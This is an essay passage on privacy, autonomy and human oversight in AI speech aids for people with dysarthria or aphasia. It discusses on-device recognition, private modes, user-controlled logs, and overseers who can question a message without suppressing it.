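Human oversight can seriously reduce a user's privacy. Most people can complain about their family, flirt or discuss their health without a third person reading what they said. A partner who checks messages can also block them. If a woman wants to report that her husband takes her money, a system that sends messages about money to him for approval would let him block the report. She needs to be able to choose a different checker, and staff should sometimes speak to her alone.

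Processing speech on the user's own device reduces the exposure of private data. Condado built a recogniser for his own speech by fine-tuning Whisper on his recordings, and his app speaks the recognised words in a synthetic voice. No audio leaves his machine. Condado and Lobo report that the larger version's word error rate on 100 new utterances fell from 30% to 12%. They estimate that others could repeat the process with a few hours of recordings and a couple of days of computing. The example is persuasive for dysarthria, though Condado is an experienced programmer. Someone with aphasia may also need a language model, and a personal device can run only a small one, which is usually less reliable.

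Local processing doesn't prevent every breach of privacy. In *I, Robot?*, Weinberg and colleagues report that the model trained on Tobias Weinberg's messages sometimes suggested intimate details about his life when he was with people who shouldn't see them. This could happen even if the data never left his phone, because those people could see the suggestions.

A private mode would help if it stopped the aid from storing a conversation or learning from it. R-SPEAK's design group considered something similar essential. The control has to be easy to find and understand, because a privacy menu full of text would exclude many people with aphasia. A large button with a picture of a closed door might work better.

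Users should also control the logs. An aid could keep them on the device, delete them after a week unless the user chooses otherwise, and let the user share one conversation without sharing the rest. This weakens oversight, because users will mostly share conversations in which they noticed a mistake. A therapist could ask for a short trial period in which the user agrees to share everything except private conversations. The sample would still be incomplete, but users would be less likely to censor themselves for months, as Weinberg did.

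The strongest objection to requiring oversight is that adults are entitled to take risks. Fluent speakers misstate their symptoms and send messages they regret, and nobody makes them get approval first. Under the Mental Capacity Act, an unwise decision is not in itself evidence that someone lacks capacity. A man who knows his aid sometimes makes mistakes may still prefer to go to the pharmacy alone.

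That is a good argument against compulsory checking, but it has limits. He can accept the risk only if someone has explained it in a way he understands, ideally by showing him some mistakes the aid has made with his own speech. He also can't accept the risk on behalf of someone who is wrongly accused of a crime because of the aid's mistake.

Letting the overseer question a message but not suppress it avoids much of the conflict. The pharmacist can ask the man to point to the right packet without calling his wife. A nurse who doubts that a patient meant to refuse an injection can ask him again with pictures, but she should not give the injection until he has answered.
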